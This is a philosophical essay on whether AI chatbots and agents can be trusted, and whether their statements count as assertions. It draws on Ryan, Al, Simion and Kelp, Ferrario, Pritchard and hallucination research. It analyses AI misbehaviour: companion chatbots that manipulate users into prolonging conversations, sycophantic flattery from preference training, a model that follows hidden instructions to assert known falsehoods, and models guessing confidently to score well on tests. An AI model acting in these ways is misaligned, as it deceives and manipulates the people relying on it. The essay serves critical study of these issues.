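A guide dog is not morally responsible for anything, so if its owner is right to trust it, a trustee does not need moral responsibility. But a dog does have feelings, and may well be fond of its owner. A hospital has no feelings, but it has duties and we can blame it for neglecting them. These cases suggest that a trustee can lack either feelings or responsibility, but they don't show that it can lack both, as Ryan thinks AI does. A prosthetic leg lacks both, but one can easily say that its wearer merely relies on it, or trusts it only in Nguyen's sense.

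Ryan would not accept the dog, given what he says about the couch. He is more accommodating about institutions. Buechner and Tavani had argued that we can trust mixed networks of people and machines, using the example of an airline passenger who resents the airline for bad service without resenting any particular member of staff. Ryan replies that the passenger resents the company, and that a user's trust in eBay is likewise trust in the company or its staff, while the user only relies on the website.

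The replies that cite animals and institutions show that trust in some non-humans can be fitting, which the evidence about word usage could not show. To extend this to chatbots, someone would have to identify what makes a guide dog or a hospital a fitting object of trust and show that a chatbot has it too.

### Al's argument from the function of trust

The philosopher Pepijn Al thinks the purpose of trust rules out trusting machines. In *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023), he asks what people need trust for, drawing on work by Thomas Simpson and on Jones's later view of trustworthiness as responsiveness to being counted on. He answers that trust makes us less vulnerable to the people we depend on. For example, when Ruth tells a friend that she is counting on her to keep a secret, Ruth makes herself a little safer.

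Relying on a car does not make it less likely to break down. In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, a summary for general readers, Al says the same of YouTube's algorithm, which will not give better recommendations because we trust it. Nor does it make sense to blame Google Maps for a wrong turn, since blame has no effect on its later directions. He concludes that we should direct both trust and blame at developers and at the organisations that use AI, because they can respond. (What makers owe in return is a separate matter.)

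This argument improves on Ryan's in two ways. It gives a reason for using trust between people as the standard, which Ryan mostly assumes. It also allows that we can trust dogs and hospitals, because Al thinks that dogs and the people in a hospital can respond to our trust. He accepts the awkward consequence that a hospital delivering perfect care would not be trustworthy if its staff were indifferent to their patients' trust, though many patients would be satisfied with the care alone.

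It is less clear that trust has only this function. It also spares us from checking everything. Nguyen's climber, for example, no longer thinks about the rope. Trust in a machine could spare us from checking in the same way. Al could call this reliance, but then he needs a further reason to think that only the first function defines trust.

### The therapy chatbot

A newer version of the objection comes close to digital humanism, a movement that insists on a firm line between people and machines that imitate them. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* (2026) warns that when people describe AI as "understanding" or "caring", they often mean that it produces certain patterns of conversation. The words keep their old associations even though their meaning has shifted. Applied to therapy chatbots, the argument is that a client who confides in one because it cares has confused two senses of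 the word. The chatbot may care in the sense that it produces kind sentences, but the client's trust would be fitting only if it cared in the ordinary sense.

*A bridge, not a destination* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about AI and therapy, shows what some people think chatbots lack. One commenter recalled their therapist's horror at what had happened to them as a child, and said this was what really started to help them heal. Another, who had used both ChatGPT and a human therapist for a year, compared the chatbot to "a plastic person". These remarks suggest that for some clients the therapist's reaction is part of the treatment, though people who comment on videos are not a representative sample and their remarks don't show how well therapy chatbots work.

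Other critics reach the same conclusion for nearly the opposite reason. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (2026) treats "trust in AI" as a metaphor and recommends talking about reliability instead, because what matters ethically is whether a tool's outputs are valid and useful. The commenter with the horrified therapist would presumably disagree, since a valid and useful remark from someone who felt nothing would not have been the same. If only outputs matter, as John McCarthy thought when he defended computer therapy, then the absence of a caring person is no objection to the chatbot. It is an objection only for someone who wanted that person, and "reliable" does not describe what they were looking for as well as "trustworthy" does.

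### Is trust between people the only model?

All these arguments take trust between people as the standard, which several writers reject. *Trust in Medical AI* (2025), which discusses diabetes apps, distinguishes trust among humans from trust between humans and AI, but holds that both share a core of reliance, adherence to ethical principles, and risk or vulnerability. *Keep Trusting* defends a legitimate use of the term "trustworthy AI" against the charge that the term is a category mistake. Donati (2025), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions*, rejects both the view that all trust in AI is misplaced and the attempt to apply "genuine" trust to it.

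A sociological version of this reply is weaker. Lancaster University's *Configuring Ethical AI in Healthcare* answers the claim that only beings with agency can enter into trusting relations by observing that people's relations with technology are also social, affective, playful and frustrating. That is true, but people can have feelings toward a machine that it doesn't deserve, as when they shout at a printer.

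The proposal of a second kind of trust is more promising, because it could show that trust in a machine is sometimes fitting. To do so, it needs an account of what makes a machine deserve that trust, and philosophers have offered several. It also has a practical drawback. Everett and colleagues note that when a familiar word gets an unfamiliar use, people tend to carry over features of its main meaning. Even if a philosopher stipulates that trust in a diabetes app involves no goodwill, a patient using the app may still assume that it does.

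### Agents that make promises

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific or limited tasks, because in 2020 he considered anything more general speculative. Al's conclusion has the same limit. Margit Sutrop, whose version of the argument Freiman also summarises, allowed that we might trust human-like AI. Today's systems are much less narrow than the ones these authors had in mind.

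Suppose Ruth asks an AI agent, a chatbot that can also operate other software, to sort out the bills for her father's care. The agent makes a plan, spends the afternoon going through two years of invoices, and writes that it will not pay anything without asking her first.

Al's argument is the most vulnerable to this case because the agent, unlike Google Maps, can respond to what Ruth tells it. If she types that she is counting on it not to pay a bill twice, her sentence becomes part of the text the model works from, and the model may check more carefully. If she complains about an error, her complaint can change what the agent does next, and also what it does next week if the software saves a note.

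It doesn't follow that the agent treats Ruth's trust as a reason to take care. Preference training rewards answers that people like, so her sentence might make the reply warmer without making the agent check more carefully. It would be better evidence if the agent took more care when more depended on its answer, even where Ruth would never notice, and refused when someone used the same words to get it to do something wrong.

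The agent has also stated a commitment, which matters on Hawley's account because she does not care about motives. If a tax adviser can be trustworthy out of fear for his licence, an agent's lack of feelings does not in itself rule out trustworthiness. But the agent's sentence may not commit anyone to anything. A human bookkeeper who broke that promise would owe Ruth an explanation and possibly money, and might lose her job. The agent can produce an apology, but it has no money or job to lose. Its ability to plan and to write promises therefore does little to weaken Ryan's claim that AI is not morally responsible.

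Tavani's reason for excusing Johnny needs revision, since nobody programs an agent's decisions line by line and the same request can lead to different actions on different days. But this variation alone doesn't make an agent blameworthy, since dice could also have landed differently and we don't blame them.

Making long plans is not evidence that an agent has feelings either, so it adds no reason, on affective accounts of trust, to count the agent as a trustee. Whether prediction alone amounts to trust depends on the concept of trust, so improving the machines will not settle the question.

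Ryan's worry about responsibility becomes more pressing. If the agent pays the care home twice, Ruth will be tempted to blame it, especially as it said it would ask first. Ryan had already allowed for machines that surprise their makers, and he would still say that the company that supplied the agent should answer for the payment.

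## Could a machine be trustworthy in a sense of its own?

Several philosophers think that a chatbot could be trustworthy by a standard suited to machines, even if it can't be trustworthy in the way a friend can. Similarly, we call a knife good if it cuts well, without assuming that it has good intentions. In *Can AI systems be trusted?*, Tacca (2025) finds that accounts allowing trust in AI fit how people use and talk about AI, but that critics say these accounts leave out the ethical core of trust.

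A chatbot that flatters Ruth every time she uses it is dependable. An account of trustworthy machines should explain what else the chatbot would need to be trustworthy.

### Doing what it is for

The philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp define trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. George is a trustworthy babysitter, for example, if he is strongly disposed to do what babysitters ought to do, such as watch and feed the children. The context determines which obligations matter and how strong the disposition must be. A doctor's patients and her hospital's investors may therefore mean different things when they call her trustworthy.

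Machines get their obligations from their functions, and Simion and Kelp distinguish two kinds of function. A design function comes from what the designers intended. An etiological function is a beneficial effect that earlier things of the same type had, and that helps explain why such things still exist. For example, cutting is an etiological function of knives because people found it useful and so kept making knives.

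If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Suppose someone designs a cancer-detection program to crash whenever it encounters a common tumour. A version of Hawley's account for machines might derive the program's commitments from its design, in which case the program would meet them all. But such programs exist because they find tumours, so Simion and Kelp can say that this one is untrustworthy.

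They also use functions to explain why different systems need different virtues. A program that scores credit applications should explain its decisions, since rejected applicants need to know how to improve their chances. A diagnostic program may not need to explain its workings to patients, who might understand little of the explanation.

One published reply objects that a system's function may work against the people who use it. Its main example is the recommender system, the kind of software that picks the next video on a social media site. Such systems exist largely because they hold people's attention and sell things, often by encouraging compulsive use.

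The objection also applies to chatbots. Suppose a company builds a companion to keep people talking for as long as possible. When Ruth says good night, it asks how she felt about something Anna once said, and Ruth stays up for another hour. The company and its imitators keep making these companions because longer conversations sell more subscriptions. Prolonging use is both the design function and the etiological function, and the companion performs it very well, so it seems to be trustworthy by Simion and Kelp's definition.

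They could answer that an etiological function requires a benefit, and that Ruth doesn't benefit from losing sleep. But the company benefits, which is enough to explain why the product exists. They could also say that chatbots have survived because they help people, so helping is their real function. This may be true, but then whether Ruth should trust her companion depends on the history of the market. Appealing to the context in which she asks doesn't help either, because context only selects among obligations the function has already supplied.

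The account can even penalise good intentions. Imagine a second company that also wants its companion to send people back to their friends, and that succeeds only slightly. Its chatbot falls short of one of its design functions, while the chatbot built only to prolong use falls short of none. The second company's chatbot therefore comes out as less trustworthy, although it is better for Ruth. (The published reply makes this point about two recommender systems, one of which slightly reduces political polarisation.)

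Functions work well as a standard for knives because the maker and the user usually want the same thing from a knife. Carter thinks Simion and Kelp largely succeed, but worries about how heavily they rely on obligations that come from functions.

### Filling a role

The reply that raises the recommender example proposes basing a machine's obligations on the role it plays among people. It draws on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's idea of a social practice, a learned pattern of behaviour that lets people use shared meanings to coordinate and hold each other to account. For example, "I'm afraid the biopsy came back positive" is a diagnosis only if the right person says it in the right setting. The patient then has a claim to treatment, and the speaker must have evidence for the diagnosis.

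An AI system joins a practice if it does something that counts as a move in it or helps people make their own moves. Its obligations come from the norms that *should* govern its role, given how its arrival changes the practice. A diagnostic program doesn't have to explain an illness to patients as long as their doctors understand the case well enough to do so. But if the doctors rely on the program so much that they lose this understanding, the program becomes obliged to explain.

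Something similar is true of confiding in people. A friend who hears about the quarrel might say that Ruth was rather hard on Anna last time. If Ruth still talks to friends like this, a chatbot that only helps her put her feelings into words may do little harm. If she has stopped because the chatbot is always available, nobody else will ask about Anna's side, so the chatbot should. The companion that keeps her up at night fails as a confidant, whatever its makers built it for, because a confidant shouldn't use someone's unhappiness to prolong a conversation.

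The reply acknowledges that practices serving unjust ends are a problem for this proposal. If a society expects girlfriends to be endlessly accommodating, an AI girlfriend doesn't become trustworthy by meeting that expectation. The norms would have to come from a fairer version of the practice, perhaps one that benefits everyone in it, but the reply leaves open how to define that version.

It is also unclear which role Ruth's chatbot has. It writes her emails like an assistant, sympathises like a friend and advises her like a counsellor. People may want a friend to take their side and a counsellor to keep some distance, and the chatbot can't do both at once.

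In *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025) propose a way to find out which norms people apply to machines in such roles. They describe each type of relationship by how much people expect it to involve care, transaction (keeping track of who owes whom), hierarchy and mating. In earlier research, a representative sample of Americans expected a lot of care and little transaction or hierarchy between siblings, and strongly expected them not to have sex. Such profiles were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting how wrong other people judged various acts to be.

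In the new studies, participants would answer the same questions about machines. In one, they would rate how important it is for a human or AI teacher to offer a student support and encouragement. In another, they would judge stories in which an AI companion comforts a sad person or dismisses their concerns. There are no results yet, but Reinecke and colleagues expect only some of the norms to carry over. For instance, they think people may resist being under an AI's authority or making sacrifices to care for one.

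Ruth's relationship with a chatbot can be expected to differ from a friendship. Friends look after each other, but if AI systems have no needs, as Reinecke and colleagues assume, Ruth can't look after a chatbot. She also can't really return its favours, and the company behind it may profit from the exchange.

Even good survey data wouldn't establish what an AI friend should do. If most people expected it to side with them in every quarrel, a flattering chatbot would satisfy that norm, but the norm might be a bad one. Reinecke and colleagues accept that their findings could inform ethical conclusions but not determine them. One approach they mention is to give weight to widely shared judgements that are robust and respond to good reasons, and to discount judgements that change with the wording of the question. They also note that norms change. Doctors once made decisions with little input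 from patients, but patients now expect to share in them.

### Reliability with values added

Zanotti and colleagues defend the phrase "trustworthy AI" as useful because "trustworthy" covers ethical matters that "reliable" leaves out. For example, some programs for detecting skin cancer perform well overall but significantly worse on dark skin. Zanotti and colleagues draw on the European guidelines, in which accuracy and resistance to attack come under only one of seven requirements. Others include privacy, fairness and human oversight.

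In their view, a trustworthy AI system is reliable and also meets ethical demands such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. They distinguish this from trustworthiness between people, which may depend on goodwill or duty, but they think both kinds add something to reliability and matter when someone is vulnerable. If Jessie holds a rickety ladder for a colleague, the colleague can't be certain that Jessie won't let go, but Jessie's moral obligation not to let go is some reassurance.

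Someone first has to establish that the system is reliable, which is difficult when nobody can follow how it reaches its outputs. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes one approach to this problem, computational reliabilism. It holds that we can be justified in believing a system's outputs without understanding its inner workings if the process that produces them gives scientifically valid results more often than not.

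The evidence for this comes from technical tests, the scientific knowledge that went into the system, and the scrutiny its outputs receive. For example, when a system called BenevolentAI suggested the drug baricitinib for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients. The team behind the system agreed that caution was needed for those patients.

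Durán and Pozzi point out that a generally reliable system may still miss one patient's cancer, and it isn't clear whether doctors may keep relying on it afterwards. They also worry about "the tyranny of the few", in which the few available indicators have too much influence on the verdict. For chatbots, the approach also suits some questions much better than others. Testers can check what a chatbot says about the dose of a drug, but there is no agreed scientific answer to whether Ruth should take some distance from her sister.

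The values that Zanotti and colleagues add would still improve Ruth's chatbot. It could tell her that it has heard only one side. It could also let her decide whether to write to Anna at all before offering a draft, and give equally good advice to someone who writes in halting English.

But the comparison with Jessie is strained. Jessie's obligation is reassuring because Jessie can recognise it and act on it, and a chatbot's transparency isn't reassuring in that way. If Ruth has any assurance that nobody trained the chatbot to flatter her, it comes from the company or an inspector. The choice of values also needs explaining. Tact matters a great deal in a confidant but not in a program that classifies moles, so a list of values that suits AI in general will probably leave out much of what makes a good adviser.

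### A history together

Mark Coeckelbergh's 2012 account of trust begins with social life rather than with the qualities of the one being trusted. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises it, people are born into a "basic confidence" in one another and only sometimes assess whether someone deserves it. On this view, trusting someone presupposes that they can use language, that both parties are free, and that they have social relations. Chatbots now use language easily, including moral language. Their freedom is more doubtful, since a company can change a chatbot's character by editing a paragraph of hidden instructions.

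Safdari (2024) argues in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations* that trust in a machine starts with empathy rather than a record of reliability. We first come to perceive the machine as something like another mind, which Safdari calls an "otheroid", and trust then develops through a rich history of interaction. This describes Ruth quite well. She never worked out how often the chatbot was right, but after months of talking to it, she tells it things first.

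This doesn't show that chatbots deserve trust, though it may be how people come to trust them. Masotti argues in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* that the emotional cues of AI systems designed for social interaction can lead people to trust them mistakenly, because we read those cues as we would in a person, where they reliably indicate trustworthiness.

After a hundred evenings of sympathy from the chatbot, Ruth knows mainly that it is sympathetic. Their long history would be better evidence of its trustworthiness if it included times when the chatbot could have let her down and she would have found out. For example, if it told her in March that she was wrong about a colleague, and the colleague later confirmed this, she has learned something about how reliable its advice is.

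### The people behind the chatbot

Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues, in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, extend trust to machines by analogy. They argue that trusting a machine's output means trusting the process that produced it and the people who organised that process, so trustworthiness belongs to a network of people and artefacts rather than to the artefact alone, and the people in the network remain responsible. Ruth's network would include the company that trained the model, the raters who chose the answers they liked, and whoever wrote the hidden instructions.

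*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), another reply to Simion and Kelp, requires the technology to be reliable and the other agents involved to be trustworthy. A good record may therefore not be enough. Suppose Ruth's AI companion has always advised her well, but its owner would retrain it to prolong conversations as soon as revenue fell. The technology is reliable for now, but Ruth would be unwise to depend on the people who control it.

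In a related view that Durán and Pozzi discuss, Philip Nickel holds that a doctor gives a program some of her own discretion when she lets it estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. She expects the program to work as it should, but the moral obligation to make sure it does falls on its developers. Ruth similarly hands over discretion when she lets an agent decide which of her father's bills to pay first.

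Durán and Pozzi object that this seems to amount to trusting the developers. Margit Sutrop accepts that conclusion and argues that trust in AI is really trust in the people and institutions responsible for it. But developers can't always foresee what a learning system will do. If the agent makes a mistake that nobody could have anticipated, Ruth may feel betrayed even though everyone behind the agent was careful.

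Other philosophers try to keep the machine itself as the trustee by attributing a minimal kind of agency to it. Starke and colleagues, whose argument Durán and Pozzi also report, use the example of the Berlin key, which people can't take out of the lock without locking the door. The key helps make residents lock the door, and in that sense it acts. If a key can be an agent, a chatbot surely can too. But we wouldn't hold the key responsible for anything, so having this kind of agency does little to show that a chatbot can have obligations.

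Caltagirone and colleagues don't think even sophisticated machines are trustworthy in themselves, so in their view Ruth's chatbot isn't either. Their view also leaves her with a practical problem, because she can't see most of the network and doesn't know who is in it.

### Trust as reliance with less checking

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, stops looking for an extra factor that turns reliance into trust. He treats reliance as basic and holds that whenever we rely on something, we also trust it to some degree. Other things being equal, we trust it more if we check it less or are more confident that it will succeed.

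Ferrario gives the example of Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Bob relies on the system appropriately, following it when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. But he keeps rereading the documentation and interrupting colleagues for second opinions, and he has had a special interface built to inspect the system's technical details. His colleagues rely on it just as appropriately with much less effort, so they trust it more. Bob may also come to trust it more as his confidence grows, even if the hospital requires him to keep making certain checks.

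Ferrario takes the role of confidence from a mathematical model by Loi and colleagues, in which trust also rises with the expected gain from relying on something. Suppose that, on a scale of how much the outcome matters to her, good advice is worth 10 to Ruth and bad advice is worth −20. If she is 90% confident that the advice is good, her expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. If she is 95% confident, it is 8.5, so she trusts the chatbot more, provided she does the same amount of checking.

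If she would lose 50 by following bad advice, her expected gain at 90% confidence falls to 4, so on this account her trust should fall too. That seems odd. Someone who leaves a baby with a neighbour has more to lose than someone who leaves an umbrella, and for that reason seems to show more trust.

Ferrario considers a system trustworthy if its capabilities, including accuracy, safety, fairness and transparency, give people reason to rely on it with a high level of trust. Reliance is calibrated when it results from these capabilities rather than from, say, a pleasant voice. Experimenters could measure this by adding an explanation feature to a system like Bob's and seeing whether doctors rely on it more appropriately and check it less over time. Ferrario concedes that researchers haven't yet systematically tested the quantitative model, and that some philosophers will always want trust in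 AI to resemble trust in people.

The approach works best where the right answer eventually becomes known, as it often does with an X-ray. For uses such as mental health support, Ferrario suggests questionnaires in which users rate the quality of what the AI tells them. But if a chatbot has just persuaded a user that she was right, she is in a poor position to judge whether its advice was good. A flattering chatbot might get excellent ratings from people who had stopped checking it, and their reliance on it would seem both efficient and appropriate.

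### A dependable flatterer

Suppose a chatbot always politely takes the side of whoever is typing. Of these proposals, role norms explain most directly why it is dependable but not trustworthy. An adviser who agrees with everyone isn't doing an adviser's job, whatever the chatbot's maker intended and however much users enjoy the agreement. This explanation depends on treating the chatbot as an adviser, but Ruth does use it as one when she asks what to do about Anna.

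Simion and Kelp can make the distinction only if chatbots like this exist because they give good advice, not because people enjoy agreement. Zanotti and colleagues can make it if flattery undermines autonomy, which is plausible when it leaves Ruth less able to see her own part in the quarrel. Ferrario also separates trustworthiness from reliability, but he needs a standard of good advice from outside his account to say when Ruth's reliance is appropriate. Safdari's account doesn't make the distinction, since a flatterer may build an especially rich history with its users.

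On the network view, the answer is mixed. If the company wanted a flatterer, some of the people in the network are untrustworthy. But preference training can also produce flattery that nobody intended. In that case the people might be decent and the software consistent, and we would still need the norms of advising to explain what went wrong. The network still matters for what happens next, because Ruth needs someone who can be held accountable for the advice, and the chatbot can't be.

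## Can we take a chatbot's word for something?

Ruth's father has a fever, and she wants to know whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. The thermometer shows 38.6. She believes it because thermometers like it are usually right, and if it turns out to be faulty, she will throw it away. Then she rings the pharmacist, who says her father shouldn't take the two drugs together. Ruth believes the pharmacist partly because pharmacists are usually right about drugs. But the pharmacist has also vouched for the answer. She should be able to explain it if Ruth asks, and if she later realises she was wrong, she ought to ring back.

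Philosophers call a statement that a speaker vouches for in this way an assertion. Taking someone's word for something means believing it because they asserted it. If Ruth types the same question into her chatbot, it isn't obvious whether the reply is more like the pharmacist's answer or the thermometer's reading.

### Can a chatbot vouch for anything?

*Chatting with Bots* (Williams and Bayne, 2024) gives several reasons to take the comparison with the pharmacist seriously. Chatbots arguably have the function of giving true and informative answers, and people would stop using them for many purposes if they rarely gave such answers. Chatbots can also switch between stating facts, asking questions and telling stories, and nobody complains that a story is false. If Ruth asks why ibuprofen is a problem, the chatbot explains that both drugs make bleeding more likely. If she shows that an answer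 was wrong, the chatbot usually withdraws it.

On the other side, the philosopher Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that assertion involves "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe", and it is doubtful that a chatbot decides or believes anything. Butlin and Viebahn, as reported by Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne, think that a speaker must also have something to lose. They imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility, and it responds to their verdicts, but a bad reputation does it no harm, so it still isn't asserting anything. They think the same is true of current chatbots, because training can adjust a model in response to people's complaints but nothing is bad for the model.

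Perhaps the company vouches for the answer instead. Philip Nickel compares talking machines to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour. She does the talking, but he is responsible for what she says. The comparison fits a bank that stands behind everything its help desk tells customers. It fits Ruth's case less well, because nobody at the company has seen the answer about ibuprofen or agreed to endorse whatever the chatbot produces.

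Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots "proto-asserters". A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks about her day is doing something like asserting, although she may only half understand the practice. They suggest that chatbots also fall somewhere between asserting and not asserting, with a different mix of abilities. This description seems right. A chatbot can explain and withdraw an answer very well, but it lacks the part of assertion that matters most to Ruth, which is having something at stake if the answer harms her father.

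A chatbot can't make amends either. *Chatbot apologies* (2025) argues that apologising requires more than asserting does, including social standing and beliefs about oneself. It says a model doesn't acquire these by repeating other people's first-person sentences. However, *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) warns against concluding too much from such conceptual points. Even if we call a chatbot's statements "quasi-assertions", they might still work much like human communication.

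### The creationist teacher

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard (2026) argues in *Generative AI is untrustworthy* that chatbots and similar systems are not trustworthy sources of information, though he accepts that they usually give accurate answers. He offers two arguments without first settling what assertion is. One is about belief, and the other is about how easily these systems could be wrong.

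The argument from belief starts with the modest condition that when we trust someone as an informant, we expect them to tell us what they believe to be true. A liar who muddles the facts and accidentally tells the truth has still betrayed us. Pritchard takes another example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, in which a creationist teaches evolution at a school. She teaches it very well because that is her job, but she doesn't believe it and keeps this to herself. Pritchard imagines a pupil who gives up the creationism he was raised with because of her lessons, then finds out that she doesn't believe what she taught. He thinks the pupil would feel betrayed, although everything she taught him was accurate.

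Pritchard argues that a chatbot can't meet this condition because it doesn't understand its own output and so can't believe it. That makes it more like a thermometer than a liar, since a liar has beliefs he could have told us.

Lackey used the teacher to make a different point, that pupils can gain knowledge from someone who doesn't have it herself. Pritchard agrees that the pupils can and should rely on what she tells them. So even if Pritchard is right about belief, Ruth may still be able to learn about ibuprofen from a chatbot.

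It is also unclear how far the teacher has betrayed her pupil. If he took her to be reporting what biologists have found, she did so faithfully. If he changed his mind partly because a clever woman he admired seemed convinced by the evidence, she misled him about what she believed. Pritchard thinks even Hawley's commitment account supports his condition, because an informant is committed to the truth of what she asserts. But a teacher could meet a commitment to teach biology accurately while privately rejecting what she taught.

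The teacher's pupils at least get the truth, but a chatbot can knowingly tell its users something false. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 is more willing than its other recent models to follow hidden instructions to assert "claims it knows to be false" if it judges the harm to be low. Someone using a product built on such instructions may get a falsehood and have no way to see why.

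### Do models have anything like beliefs?

Anthropic assumes that chatbots can know things when it uses the word "knows", but Pritchard denies this. He argues that these systems have learned to imitate human reasoning from enormous amounts of human text, and that imitating reasoning isn't the same as reasoning. He acknowledges that there is some disagreement about whether they understand anything.

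Experiments on models' internal activity give the dissenters some support. While a language model processes a sentence, this activity is a long list of numbers, which researchers can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. Williams and Bayne describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who studied two models from the LLaMA family and found directions in this space that track whether a statement is true. When they pushed the activity along these directions, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false. The models therefore seem to use this information, not just contain it. Other researchers warn against reading too much into such findings, and think a representation can resemble a belief more or less closely.

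Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was in fact unsure of. This is a reason not to simply take the model's word, but it is also a difficulty for Pritchard's claim that a model could never meet his condition. A thermometer can't be unsure of its reading. If something in the model separates answers it is sure of from guesses, it could in principle present only the former as true, so it would be failing a condition it could meet.

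### Indifference to truth

*ChatGPT is bullshit*, a well-known 2024 paper by Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argues that language models produce text that sounds right and have no concern for truth, so their output is bullshit even when it happens to be correct. The term comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, for whom a liar cares about the truth, since he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true. The paper also argues that calling the errors "hallucinations" is misleading, because the word suggests that the model has misperceived something.

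Pritchard makes a similar point using Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference". His evidence is that when users object to a false answer, the chatbot usually agrees at once that it was wrong. Pritchard thinks a confused expert would need persuading and a deceiver would stick to the story, so the chatbot is neither.

But an honest person also gives way when someone points out a plain mistake. We would learn more from how the chatbot responds to mistaken objections. If Ruth insists that ibuprofen is fine and the chatbot gives up its correct answer as readily as it would a wrong one, its agreement has little to do with the truth. A chatbot that holds firm when it is right and gives way when it is wrong is hard to call indifferent to the truth.

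The charge also fits some stages of a model's training better than others. Training a model only to continue text does not favor a true sentence over an equally likely false one. Developers then train the model further, partly to give correct answers, and this reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. This leaves the question of why so many false statements remain.

### Why models guess

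In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The researchers explain such errors in two steps, one for each stage of training.

A model trained on text can learn anything that follows a pattern, such as spelling. Birthdays don't follow one, so it can learn only those that appear in its training text. To estimate how many it has missed, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a fifth of the birds in a birdwatcher's notebook are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird is of a species new to her is also about a fifth. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It has learned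 that sentences about birthdays end in a date, so it supplies one. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear in the text many times.

This is a special case of a more general result. Any language model can double as a judge of whether a statement is true, if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a high enough probability. Suppose we test this judge on a mixture of half true statements and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly,

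rate of errors when writing ≥ 2 × rate of errors when judging

The exact version subtracts two terms. Both are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones, as with birthdays, and the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. So a model that can't distinguish true birthdays from false ones will also generate false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

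These errors are not inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make them. Further training could make a model more willing to admit uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore scores better on average than admitting uncertainty. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Makers choose and adjust models partly by their scores, so models stay in what the paper calls "test-taking" mode and guess when unsure.

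The published version of this work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, shows the cost of such scoring. The researchers had GPT-5 answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and compare its answers, and they withheld the answer if the two disagreed. Its wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%. But its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a ranking by accuracy alone would have placed the more honest system lower. The result also suggests that much of the difference between GPT-5's knowledge and its guesses was there to find, although its ordinary answers didn't show it. (How to get a system to express its uncertainty is a design question.)

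If this account is right, it is not quite accurate to accuse chatbots of "indifference to truth". A student who guesses in an exam is trying to give the true answer, because only the true answer earns marks, but she hides that she is guessing. An examiner may not mind. Ruth would, because she needs to know whether to ring the pharmacist.

### Reliable but not safe

Pritchard's other argument doesn't depend on what goes on inside a chatbot. He says that an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to happen. A source of information is therefore safe if it could not easily have been wrong, and a source can nearly always be right without being safe.

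In one of Pritchard's examples, a parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw makes it nearly fail on every jump. He calls it reliable, because it usually works, but not safe. In another, someone concludes from the odds alone that their lottery ticket has lost. They are almost certainly right, but Pritchard says they don't know it, because the ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. If a friend tore up our ticket because of the odds alone, we would be appalled and say the friend didn't know it had lost. The ticket holder can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper, which takes care to print the right numbers.

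Pritchard holds that relying on a source is appropriate only if the source is safe, and that knowledge also requires safety. He argues that generative AI is unsafe because it can go wrong easily and in surprising ways. For example, a system may describe one picture correctly but get another completely wrong, even though the two look identical to people. He concludes that such systems are untrustworthy and that we can't gain knowledge just by trusting them.

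Suppose Ruth can choose between two chatbots, each of which is right 99 times in 100. Chatbot A is wrong only about telephone numbers, which come up in one question in a hundred. Chatbot B can be wrong about anything, and its wrong answers look just like its right ones. Both correctly tell Ruth that her father shouldn't take ibuprofen with his blood thinner. Chatbot B might have answered that question wrongly, whereas Chatbot A would have been wrong only if she had asked about a telephone number. So only Chatbot A is a safe source about medicines, even though both have the same overall record.

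Once Ruth notices the pattern, she can look up telephone numbers elsewhere and accept everything else Chatbot A tells her. She would have to check all hundred of Chatbot B's answers to catch its one error. If she asks it fifty questions and checks nothing, the chance that she accepts at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%.

### Is safety the right test?

The parachute is a weaker example than it seems. Nobody should jump with a parachute that fails once in a hundred jumps, whether or not it nearly fails on the others. Pritchard points out that skydivers carry a second parachute, but that also makes death much less likely, so it doesn't show that they care about safety apart from the probability of dying. Suppose one parachute opens only at the last moment but has failed just once in ten million jumps, while another opens smoothly except when a hidden fault stops it, once in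 a thousand jumps. Most people would presumably choose the first, if they believed the figures.

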